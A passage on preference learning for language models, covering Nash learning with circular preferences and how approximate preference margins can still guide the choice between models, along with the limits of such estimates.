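Some researchers respond to circular preferences by abandoning rewards. In Nash learning, which Raheja and Pochhi describe, developers look for a policy that wins at least half of its comparisons against any other policy. If people choose A over B, B over C and C over A, each 75% of the time, that policy produces each answer a third of the time. The method works with circular preferences because it needs only choice rates. But choice rates don't distinguish a small improvement that everyone notices from a vital one that everyone notices, and margins are meant to preserve that distinction.

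### Why approximate margins can still help

A developer doesn't always need exact margins to choose the right model. Suppose one model's improvements have a larger total value than another's, and every estimated margin is within a factor of $k$ of the true difference. A developer who compares the estimated totals can choose the wrong model only if the larger true total is at most $k^2$ times the smaller one. If every margin is within a factor of 2, that limit is 4.

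In Whitfill and Slocum's example, a medical correction worth 100 competes with improvements in spelling and style worth 0.4 in total. The developer would still choose the right model even if the medical estimate were 15 times too small and the other estimates were 15 times too large.

The experiments support using imperfect information about strength. When payments and win counts favoured different models, the payments usually matched the annotators' overall choice. Kaufmann and colleagues' reward models improved when agreement between annotators was used to indicate strength. Neither result required proof that the margins were correct. Shirali and colleagues also show that a little information about annotators can help. They derive an approximate correction to DPO for datasets in which each label comes with a second label from the same user, though it doesn't recover the average reward exactly.

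Such approximations work only when the errors are bounded. If annotators consistently miss a wrong dose, the estimated margin may be 0 or favour the dangerous answer, so it is not within any finite factor of the true difference. The same is true of the 60–40 split in which the minority loses ten times as much as the majority gains, because the pooled margin has the wrong sign.
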